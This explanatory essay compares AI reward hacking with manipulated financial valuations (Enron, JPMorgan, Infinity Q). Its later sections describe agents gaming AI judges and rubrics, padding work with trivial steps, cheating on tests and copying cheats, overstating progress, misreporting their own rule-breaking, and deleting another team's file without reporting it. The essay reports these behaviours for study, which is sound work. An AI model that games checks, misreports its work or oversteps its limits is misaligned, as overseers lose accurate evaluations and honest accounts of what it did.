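The idea behind MONA predates the paper. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) suggested asking an AI system for a plan and rewarding it based on how good the plan looks to people, regardless of how well the plan later works. To earn an undeserved reward, the system would have to fool the person reading the plan. Karnofsky thought this would be much less risky than rewarding real-world results, which a system could manipulate in many more ways.

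The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed the proposal with Karnofsky at length and then criticised it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. One of MONA's authors later confirmed to Byrnes that MONA is the same idea. In Byrnes's version, the AI thinks without access to the outside world and proposes a step. A person sometimes audits the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses the audit to adjust only the thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem it targets, which is that an AI might gain a little money or influence improperly, score better as a result, and learn to do so more boldly.

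Byrnes is more worried that an AI could still form dangerous goals. An AI that thinks for a long time before each proposal learns to plan, invent strategies and predict what its auditors will like. Auditors care about consequences, so thinking about consequences helps the AI predict their scores, and it may come to care about those consequences itself. It might then use an approved step to begin a plan of its own, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

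In a reply Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky accepts that this could happen but considers it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from directly rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky's optimism makes most sense if an AI learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, and doubts that such training would produce the most powerful systems. Byrnes also warns that these criticisms assume future AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and may not apply to language models. The MONA experiments can't settle the disagreement, because they measured hacking on small tasks and didn't test for long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues themselves say it is reasonable to worry that an agent might act now to commit its future selves to its own aims.

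A more immediate objection is that MONA makes agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of its 37th move, which experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who judged moves in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of capability because, they argue, people can't tell a brilliant but incomprehensible strategy from a harmful one when the reward may be wrong. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. One of them told a reader that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. That reason is weaker now that METR routinely screens its benchmark runs for hacking. But nobody has yet measured how much capability agents lose under MONA on realistic work. The team had tried more realistic settings and found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step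 training to work on language models at the time.

Byrnes thinks such an AI might be unable to do anything important, mainly because an auditor lacks the context of the project. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question or a waste of time, and only someone who knows the design well can tell. The auditor must also be able to pick the useful proposal from perhaps thousands that look similar, because the AI has learned to seek only the auditor's approval. Requests for information are especially hard to judge. If an AI asks to buy a $225 safety standard, the auditor can't tell whether it is uncertain about a rule or has learned that such requests score well.

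In the comments on their post, the MONA researchers reply that the overseer sees the history of the task and can correct many errors at the next step. If an agent booking a restaurant clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer can approve going back. Another contributor to the project suggests having AI systems debate each proposed step to help a human judge. These replies are convincing for short tasks, where the history is easy to read and a mistake soon becomes obvious, but less so for a billing system. If the agent proposes a new format for renewal dates, the engineer has to know which other programs read those dates, and a mistake may not show for eleven months. Someone would have to follow the project closely from the beginning or spend much of each audit catching up.

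MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, some MONA agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, rather than MONA, kept this from increasing their reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, if the developer keeps the steps small enough to evaluate.

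Whether MONA prevents a hack depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the billing agent submits its tests and invoice rules together for a single reward, it can write thin tests to suit incomplete rules within one step, and MONA no longer removes the incentive to do so. Smaller steps prevent this, but the overseer must make more judgements, and each depends on more of the project's context. At any step size, the agent still gains by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is.

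## How companies and funds have manipulated model-based values

Managers who value their own assets can also gain by making unfinished business look better than it is. Regulators and prosecutors have investigated several managers who did this or were accused of it. The cases differ mainly in which part of the valuation the managers interfered with.

### Enron: taking the profit early

The energy company Enron used models to value its long-term contracts and reported the entire estimated value of each contract as income when it signed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved this method for Enron's natural gas trading in 1992. Enron later extended it to other businesses, where future revenues and costs were much harder to estimate.

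Enron's method puts pressure on a company to keep signing large contracts, even when its forecasts are honest. The twenty-year electricity contract, for example, is worth $9.8 million at a discount rate of 8%, and the company reports the whole amount as profit at signing. Over the next twelve months, the contract adds only about $0.8 million of income, which is 8% of its value. To report the same profit again, the company has to sign another contract about as large.

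Enron's best-known example is an April 2000 deal to stream films for the video rental chain Blockbuster. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against Kevin Howard and Michael Krautz, two executives of Enron's broadband unit, Enron did not have the technology to deliver films on demand over its network when the deal was signed. Blockbuster still needed the rights to distribute new releases online, and warned that getting them could take years.

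The deal is often cited as a case of booking profit at signing, but the profit came later. By late summer the broadband unit expected to miss its earnings target for the year, and Howard asked a finance specialist whether the contract could produce earnings by December. The SEC alleged that the unit then took these steps:

1. It estimated the revenue it would earn over the life of the contract.
2. It set up a joint venture and transferred the contract to it.
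3. It sold part of its stake in the venture to an investment vehicle created by a Canadian bank, CIBC, for the present value of part of the expected cash.
4. It recorded the proceeds as earnings straight away.

Enron reported $53 million from the sale in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001.

A sale normally improves the evidence for a valuation, because a buyer who might lose money has a reason to check the price. According to the SEC, these investors had no such reason. Enron could treat the proceeds as earnings instead of debt only if CIBC had its own money at risk, equal to 3% of the vehicle's capital. But Enron had orally promised CIBC that it would not lose that money. The other outside partner in the venture, a small supplier called nCube, expected its money back within months, plus a fixed profit of $100,000 to $200,000. Krautz allegedly told nCube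 that the promise couldn't go into the written agreement because it would "blow the accounting treatment".

The contract was also close to collapse. Blockbuster could cancel if Enron failed to sign up four regional telephone companies by December 2000, and Enron did not sign them up. The two companies agreed not to cancel before March, and the SEC alleged that they did so largely to let the sale go through. The day before the sale closed, a lawyer who had worked on the extension wrote that he expected the contract to end within two months. It ended on 9 March 2001, eleven months after signing. Enron reported the $58 million for that same quarter and went bankrupt in December.

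A jury acquitted Krautz in 2006 and convicted Howard, according to *Federal Appeals In Complex Commercial Litigation* (2008). The trial judge then threw out Howard's convictions because the prosecution had relied partly on a faulty legal theory. The Fifth Circuit (2008), a federal appeals court, agreed, without deciding whether the profits were genuine. A notice to victims, *ATTENTION ALL POTENTIAL VICTIMS*, gave May 2009 as the date for a new trial.

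### JPMorgan: choosing within a range

Companies can manipulate a value without a sham sale. In early 2012 the London desk of JPMorgan's chief investment office held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to repay their debts. Dealers quote two prices for such a contract, a lower one at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. Accounting rules let the owner use whichever price between these two best represents fair value, and many owners use the midpoint.

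Suppose dealers will buy a contract at 98 and sell it at 100. An owner who values it at 100 instead of the midpoint, 99, is using a price that a dealer really quoted and raises the value by only about 1%, but on a $10 billion position that adds about $100 million. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that JPMorgan's London desk had stopped using midpoints as its losses grew and had moved its valuations towards the favourable end of the range.

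According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), the bank admitted that a trading desk's subjective methods had made it easier for traders to mismark the portfolio, and that spreadsheet mistakes had caused large valuation errors. Internal reviews found that the bank's valuation control group, whose job was to catch mismarking, was "woefully ineffective" and not independent enough of the traders.

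The firms on the other side of some of the desk's trades valued them at $500 million less than the desk did, and demanded collateral from JPMorgan to cover the difference. JPMorgan's own investment bank also used far more conservative prices for the same kind of derivative. By late April 2012 senior managers knew that those prices would have added about $750 million to the office's first-quarter losses. They rewrote the valuation control policies before filing the quarter's results, but did not properly inform the board's audit committee.

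The overvaluation lasted only months, and the collateral demands did much to expose it. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, and the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank paid about $920 million in penalties to four regulators, including $200 million to the SEC.

The evidence about the bank's controls is stronger than the evidence about the traders' intent. Prosecutors charged two traders, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, with conspiring to hide losses. Neither appeared in court, and Spain refused to extradite Martin-Artajo. In *Acting U.S. Attorney Announces Filing Of Motion To Dismiss Pending Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2017), prosecutors said they no longer felt able to rely on their main witness, the trader Bruno Iksil. The SEC dropped its civil case against the same two men soon afterward,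 according to Fox Business' *SEC to Drop Civil Charges Against Ex-J.P. Morgan 'London Whale' Traders*. It is hard to prove that someone chose a mark dishonestly when every mark lies inside a permitted range.

### Infinity Q: changing what the model calculates

Infinity Q, a New York investment firm, ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that it said held about $3 billion in total. It told investors that an independent service calculated the value of its derivatives, but the firm's founder, James Velissaris, operated the service's software and could change the calculation.

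Many of the funds' derivatives were variance swaps, which pay more when an index moves more. A corridor variance swap counts movements only on days when the index lies between two limits, so a wider corridor makes the swap more valuable to a buyer. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) describes four ways Velissaris inflated the values.

**Editing the code.** The program for one swap counted a day if the index was above the lower limit *and* below the upper one. Velissaris changed "and" to "or". Every number is either above the lower limit or below the upper one, so every day now counted. When SEC staff changed the word back, the swap's value fell by about $5 million. On another swap, the index had to be above 3,849.97, but it stood at 3,774.88. Velissaris lowered the limit by 200 in the code, and six weeks later the fund reported the swap's value as about $342,000. The index never reached the real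 limit, and the swap expired worthless in June 2020.

Velissaris entered a false start date for one swap, February 2020 instead of December. The fund valued the swap at more than $15 million in July, but with the correct date it was worth about $5 million at the end of August.

**Picking the wrong model.** The service had a standard program for valuing corridor swaps, with code that customers couldn't edit, and asked Infinity Q to use it. In November 2020, the mutual fund used it for only 24 of its 156 corridor swaps. For 19 others, Velissaris chose a program for ordinary variance swaps, which have no corridor.

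Velissaris chose favourable market data from the service, which offered as many as 90 sets of volatility estimates taken at different times of day. For two swaps on the same index with the same end date, he used the 10 a.m. London data for the one that gained from volatility and the 4 p.m. data for the one that lost from it.

The edits to the code were hard to see because they did not change the terms on the main screen, which showed a different corridor from the one the program used. When the SEC asked Infinity Q how it valued certain positions, the firm sent screenshots of that screen without the code.

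Outside valuation firms later recalculated the funds' past values and found a modest overstatement that jumped when the pandemic hit markets in March 2020.

| Month end | Mutual fund, reported ($m) | Mutual fund, recalculated ($m) | Mutual fund overvalued by | Hedge fund overvalued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 173 | 171 | 1% | 20% |
| December 2018 | 429 | 400 | 7% | 12% |
| December 2019 | 770 | 678 | 14% | 16% |
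| March 2020 | 1,052 | 635 | 66% | 137% |
| September 2020 | 1,635 | 1,149 | 42% | 84% |
| December 2020 | 1,808 | 1,399 | 29% | 70% |

In March 2020 the funds were short of cash because the banks on the other side of their swaps were demanding tens of millions of dollars in collateral. Velissaris sought a $100 million loan and didn't get it. The mutual fund then reported a gain of 8.95% for the first quarter, while its benchmark, a hedge fund index, lost 8.98%. New investors sent hundreds of millions of dollars, which kept both funds operating. Anyone who bought into the mutual fund at the end of that month received assets worth about $60 for every $100 paid. The overstatement shrank as a percentage over the rest of the year, mainly because the fund grew, but in dollars it barely changed, from $417 million in March to $409 million in December.

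Like Enron, Infinity Q had to keep finding new profits. A swap has a definite payout when it ends, so the fund took a loss when a swap with an inflated value ended. The SEC alleged that Velissaris covered these losses by adding new swaps and inflating their values too.

Many people had noticed problems. A bank valued two of the funds' swaps at $71,968 and $65,726, while Infinity Q reported each at more than $15 million. The two funds held equal shares of one trade, but in November 2020 Infinity Q valued one share at $8.5 million and the other at $10.7 million. Some reported values would have required negative volatility, which is impossible. As early as April 2018, the company that kept the mutual fund's accounts had told Infinity Q that it would treat a price as Infinity Q's own if Infinity Q could change the model's inputs. This was correct, and is essentially the rule for third-party prices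 under the fair value hierarchy, but investors were still told that the prices were independent.

The auditor's check failed because Velissaris also controlled the documents it relied on. When the auditor chose a $22 million swap for an outside expert to value, Velissaris replaced the contract's terms with forged ones, and the expert arrived at nearly the same figure as Infinity Q. Under the real terms the swap was worth $4.6 million, and it paid about $4 million when it ended three months later.

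The scheme ran for at least four years, from February 2017 to February 2021. The SEC began asking questions in May 2020, and Velissaris responded with altered policies and invented minutes of valuation meetings. The breakthrough came in January 2021, when SEC staff got read-only access to the funds' portfolios in the pricing service and could read the code. Infinity Q cut off Velissaris's access on 19 February, and the mutual fund stopped letting investors withdraw.

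The complaint contains allegations, but Velissaris later pleaded guilty to fraudulently inflating the funds' assets. *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison and ordered to forfeit about $22 million, and that the derivatives sold for hundreds of millions of dollars less than their stated values. A judge later ordered him to pay the two funds more than $126 million, according to Law360's *USA v. VELISSARIS*. In March 2026, another judge added a $2.2 million penalty in a case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives (Bloomberg Law's *Infinity Q Founder to Pay CFTC $2 Million Without Restitution* (2026)).

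### Private funds: values that matter most before the results

Over about ten years, a private equity fund buys whole companies, improves or reorganises them, and sells them. Until a company is sold, the fund's manager estimates its value, usually every quarter. Managers typically start raising their next fund after a few years, when investors have little to judge them by except these estimates.

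In *How Fair Are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (2013), Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke compared funds' interim valuations with the cash that investors eventually received. They used the records of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Over a fund's whole life, the valuations understated later payouts by about 35% on average. The exception was the period when the manager was raising the next fund. Valuations rose during that period and gradually fell back after the fundraising ended.

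That pattern looks like manipulation, but managers might also choose to raise money just after their companies have done well. *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, 2019) found that some poor performers did seem to inflate their returns while raising money. These managers were also less likely to raise another fund, which suggests that investors often detected the inflation. The best performers seemed to understate their values. A manager with a strong record gains little from a high valuation today and may prefer to avoid an embarrassing fall later.

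Interim values also tend to be smooth. A manager may change a valuation only partway when new information arrives, out of caution or because a steady return attracts investors. A simple model is

reported value now = last reported value + λ × (true value now − last reported value)

where λ is the share of the gap that the manager closes each quarter. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a fund's true value falls from 100 to 70 and then recovers to 90. The manager reports 85 and then 87.5, so investors see a fall of 15% instead of 30%. If the true changes in value are independent from quarter to quarter, the reported changes have a variance of λ/(2 − λ) times the true variance. At λ = 0.5 that is a third, and the fund looks little more than half as volatile as it is. No single value in the series need be dishonest.

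### How common manipulation is

Regulators' cases include only people who got caught, so they can't show how often manipulation happens. Statistical studies cover many more valuations, but they have to infer manipulation from patterns that often have another explanation.

*Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (Bollen and Pool, 2009) found that hedge funds reported far more small monthly gains than small losses. The gap disappeared in the months leading up to an audit and among funds whose assets were easy to trade. This suggests that managers reported small losses as gains when nobody could easily check.

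Jorion and Schwarz (2014) offered a more innocent explanation for the jump at zero in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting? Or Not?* Many managers take a fee of around 20% of gains but nothing from losses. Monthly gains between 0% and 1% before the fee fall between 0% and 0.8% after it, so the same number of months is packed into a range four-fifths as wide. This makes small gains look 25% more common than small losses even if every manager is honest. The jump is therefore weak evidence of misreporting by itself, though their argument doesn't show that managers are honest.

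*Bank Valuation and Accounting Discretion During a Financial Crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2012) found that during the 2008 crisis, US banks valued property-related assets on their books at more than investors seemed to think they were worth. Weaker banks also used their discretion in classifying mortgage securities to make their books look better. Part of the gap between book values and investors' valuations may reflect investors' fear during the panic rather than inflated book values.

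Banks sometimes have reason to report lower values. In *Big Bath Accounting Using Fair Value Measurement Discretion During the Financial Crisis*, Fiechter and Meyer found that US banks that were already doing badly seemed to take extra losses on their Level 3 assets, which are valued from unobservable inputs. A bank in that position can blame the crisis for the whole loss and report better profits afterward. A test only for inflated values would miss these extra losses.

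Other studies find that managers' estimates are quite informative. Altamuro and Zhang (2013) examined banks' rights to collect fees for handling mortgage payments. Level 3 values for these rights reflected later cash flows better than Level 2 values did, probably because managers knew more about the loans than was available in market data. In *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2016), Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan found that investors in closed-end funds, whose shares trade on an exchange, gave Level 3 values about as much weight as more observable ones. By contrast, investors heavily discounted banks' Level 3 values in the studies Bischof and colleagues reviewed. Doubts about a bank's Level 3 assets may therefore be as much about the bank as about the use of a model.

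A transfer into Level 3 is equally hard to interpret. When trading stopped in 2008, many mortgage securities no longer had quoted prices, and the rules required banks to value them with more judgement. But the same transfer also let a bank replace a low market price with a higher estimate. In October 2008 the International Accounting Standards Board let companies stop using fair value altogether for some assets, backdated to July. Banks that did this could keep that summer's losses on those assets out of their profits.

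Critics argued that fair value accounting worsened the financial crisis by forcing banks to record losses and then sell assets, pushing prices down further. Laux and Leuz concluded in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (2010) that fair value accounting was unlikely to have been a major factor. Most bank loans were not on the books at fair value, and regulators ignored many fair value changes when they calculated banks' capital. The rules also allowed banks to depart from distressed-sale prices. Laux and Leuz thought it more likely that banks had overvalued their assets than that the rules had forced them to record excessive losses.

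### Private credit

The same questions now apply to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans until borrowers repay them. Few of these loans trade, so their valuations depend heavily on the interest rate the manager thinks a new lender would demand. If a new lender would demand 12%, a $100 loan that pays $10 a year and has five years left is worth about $93, but a manager who assumes 10.5% would value it at about $98.

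A fund may also let a struggling borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying it. The fund still records the interest as income, although it has received no cash. Many US funds that lend this way publish a value for each loan every quarter, so outsiders can at least see when two funds value the same loan differently.

In March 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of how firms value private assets, including loans. The regulator found much good practice, such as using outside valuers and consistent methods. But firms had often failed to identify or record some conflicts of interest, including those that arise when they use valuations to market new funds or secure borrowing. Many also had no clear process for revaluing assets between scheduled dates when markets moved suddenly. These weaknesses in controls do not show that the values were wrong.

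### The main manoeuvres

Most of the conduct described above fits one of five types. Each warning sign can have an innocent cause, so it justifies a closer look but does not prove manipulation.

| Manoeuvre | How it works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising early | The company reports a contract's expected profit before it has earned it | Profits grow while cash does not, and each year needs more new deals |
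| Choosing within a range | The owner picks the most favourable of several defensible prices | The marks nearly all lean the same way, and the other side of the trade disagrees |
| Altering inputs | Someone changes the terms, data or code that the model uses | The model's terms don't match the contract, or one asset has two values |
| Reclassifying | The owner moves an asset to a category that allows more judgement or avoids a loss | Transfers cluster when prices fall or just before a reporting date |
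| Smoothing | The owner passes on only part of each change in value | Returns are much steadier than those of similar assets that trade |

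## How agents inflate the apparent value of unfinished work

Velissaris knew what changing one word of code would do to a swap's reported price, but an agent's unfinished work can also look more valuable than it is without anyone intending it. In the simplest case, the agent does nothing unusual, and the overseer picks the plan with the highest estimate from several.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

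Suppose a company is considering ten plans for its billing system, and each would in fact give a 0.50 chance of getting through the year. The overseer doesn't know this and estimates each plan separately. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is roughly what 25 rollouts per plan would give. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be

0.50 + 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.65

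where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen plan is still worth 0.50. None of the estimates was biased, and the extra 0.15 comes entirely from picking the highest. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. With 100 such plans, the chosen one would look worth about 0.75.

Real plans differ in quality, so choosing by estimate does help. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best-looking of ten will have an estimate of about 0.72 and a true value of about 0.61. The overseer does better than by choosing at random, but will overestimate the plan's value by about 0.11 if they rely on the estimate.

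Choosing the plan with the highest estimate favors plans that are hard to judge. Suppose all ten are again worth 0.50, but nine have familiar designs with estimation errors of 0.05 and the tenth has an unusual design with an error of 0.20. The unusual plan will get the highest estimate about 36% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten had the same error. Developers run a similar risk when they use step judges to choose among attempts. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), these judges can give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps, so the attempt with the best score may be one that looks convincing but fails.

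A bank that collects ten honest quotes for a bond and books the highest tends to overvalue the bond. JPMorgan's London desk also took prices from the favourable end of a range, but it had losses to hide. An overseer with nothing to hide can overvalue a plan in the same way, by sensibly choosing the one with the highest estimate and then taking that estimate at face value.

### How training repeats the selection

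Training against a learned judge repeats this selection thousands of times. GRPO, for example, reinforces the attempts that scored above their group's average. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores favours different attempts each time, so much of its effect on training averages out. A bias, such as a preference for long answers, favours the same kind of attempt every time, so training makes that kind more common. The overseer with ten plans overvalued one of them but did not change the plans, whereas training changes what the agent will produce next.

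Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to score each answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 other medical questions with criteria written by physicians. Both the cheap judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much to run graded these answers.

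Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Anyone who saw only the training judge's scores would have thought that both models were still improving.

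The stronger judge is also a model and can be wrong. But if it were just too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, rather than falling while the other judge's rose. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which also supports the researchers' reading. These were single answers, not long agent tasks, but Choudhury's household agent showed the same pattern when the researcher could measure actual success.

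A judge that looks safe to an overseer early in training may have a flaw that the agent has not yet learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues gave a judge one known bias at a time. On instruction-following tasks, a bias towards certain words began to distort training at about step 116, while a bias towards answers that praise themselves did so only at about step 478. The favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary improvement probably helped to spread them, whereas self-praise had been more common in bad answers.

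A developer can get the same result without training the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that repeatedly changed an agent to raise an AI judge's score. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the agent's output came to imitate wording that the judge favoured. Nothing in the record of changes had pointed the optimiser towards that weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares exploitation through training, selection and prompts, but cautions that the studies use different tasks and judges. They support a common mechanism but not a general estimate of its effect.

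### Satisfying a rubric without doing better work

To study which criteria a model learns to satisfy, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. Every 25 updates, they had three leading models check each criterion for which the trained model had newly earned credit, and they counted the credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

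With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The denominators differ, but the comparison suggests that a judge's accuracy on ordinary work poorly predicts its accuracy on work produced to score well with it.

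The cases where judges wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. In the largest, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a rubric might require the billing agent's plan both to test the invoice rules and to explain how to reverse the switch. A judge that gives full credit for the tests alone makes the plan look safer than it is. In another group, the judge credited something the answer had only implied, and in the third, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the errors were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions for both.

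Using a better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's when they had the rubric, and the reverse without it. After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria were about whether an answer contained something, so adding material was an easy way to satisfy them.

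The closest accounting match to a model satisfying a rubric too literally is CIBC's 3% stake in Enron's Blockbuster deal. According to the SEC, the stake met the rule on paper but carried no real risk. Enron had to hide the promise that removed the risk, but with a model, usually nothing is hidden, and a careful reader who has the answer and the rubric can see what is missing.

### Padding work with steps that score

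If a judge averages its scores for individual steps, an agent can raise the average by adding easy steps. Suppose eight of the billing agent's ten steps are sound, for a score of 0.80. If it adds 30 trivial but correct steps, such as confirming that a file still exists, the score rises to 38/40 = 0.95, even though the two bad steps remain.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of "step inflation" in mathematics. The reward gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the judge's overall verdict. During training, the reward and the number of steps in each solution rose together, and the judge noticed only a few of the wrong steps in the longer solutions. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, some models reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 training steps while their accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell to nearly zero. In one pattern, the model attempted the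 assigned problem and then appended a different, already solved problem, and the judge gave full marks.

Other ways of scoring can favour too few steps. If a judge multiplies the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues' judge did, ten steps that each score 0.98 give 0.82, but a single such step gives 0.98. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against a step judge eventually wrote one reasoning step and stopped. An overseer should therefore be suspicious if the number of steps rises or falls markedly but success does not change.

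The reward can go wrong even if the agent adds no worthless steps. In *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026) reduced the penalty on sound steps in attempts that ended with a wrong answer, so that training would preserve those steps. They did not give the steps a positive reward, because this could encourage "plausible but ineffective" reasoning.

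An agent pads its work by adding steps that earn credit but contribute nothing to the result. Enron similarly reported gains ahead of results by recording a contract's whole expected profit at signing, though even a doubtful contract might eventually bring in cash.

### Passing tests without solving the problem

In the MONA experiments, an agent that wrote its own tests learned to write trivial ones. Agents also cheat on tests supplied by others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

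Cheating then spread among the agents. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work.

When a company's agents rebuild forty billing systems and share their code, one agent's inadequate tests can spread to the others. If they do, all forty value estimates will be too high for the same reason, and averaging them won't remove the error.

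Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating inflated the scores of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks by auditing each attempt. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. The cheats included looking up published solutions and reading files that held the answers. Earlier audits in the same field had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, so an overseer can't assume that a low reported rate means little cheating.

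An agent can also write code that passes its tests legitimately but is unfit to use. This is consistent with the lower scores METR found when graders judged agents' work as a whole. Maintainers also have to judge code as a whole.

In accounting, the clear counterpart to tampering with tests is altering the inputs to a valuation model. An agent that edits a test file acts much like Velissaris, who forged a swap's terms for the auditor. If the agent only writes tests that check little, it has forged nothing, because each test result is true, and it is closer to an owner who values an asset using accurate but favourable data.

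### Overstating progress in reports

An agent also describes its own work, and the overseer may rely on that description when the work is hard to check directly. Chen and colleagues say that one typical failure of agents on long tasks is declaring a half-finished job done. The agent may have lost track of an earlier requirement, so its report can mislead the overseer even if it is an honest mistake.

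Training can make this inflation worse if the judge gives higher scores to confident reports. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer explicitly praised itself. Training with the unmodified judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. This shows that rewarding self-praise can leave a model worse than before training, but not how much ordinary judges reward it, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus.

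Agents' accounts of their own conduct are also unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five broke them. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking an agent how likely its unfinished work is to succeed is a different test, because it calls for a forecast rather than an account of past conduct.

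If an agent gives each of 20 billing systems a 0.90 chance of getting through the year and only 12 do, its forecasts were overconfident by an average of 0.30. The overseer can't know this until the year ends. If the developer meanwhile rewards the agent for the probability it states, the agent gets the most reward by stating 1.00 every time.

Private equity managers have a similar opportunity while raising their next fund, but they have a reputation with investors to protect. The billing agent can receive its full training reward for an optimistic report eleven months before the first wrong invoice goes out.

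### How much models differ

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

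| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

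Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An overseer who checked only the free space would have counted the job as a success.

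The rates don't measure how much cheating raised the apparent value of the work, or whether work done without cheating would have lasted. They also leave out much of the inflation that involves no cheating, such as when an agent writes an incomplete test suite in good faith or chooses a plan because its estimated value happened to be too high. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate therefore doesn't mean that an overseer can trust 99.2% of its value estimates.

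The rates also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses tasks with several tool-using steps, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, while all but one of the models cheated in the study by Kouremetis. The rates are also uncertain because cheating is hard to detect reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, and both can be unreliable. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

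### Misstatement without a motive

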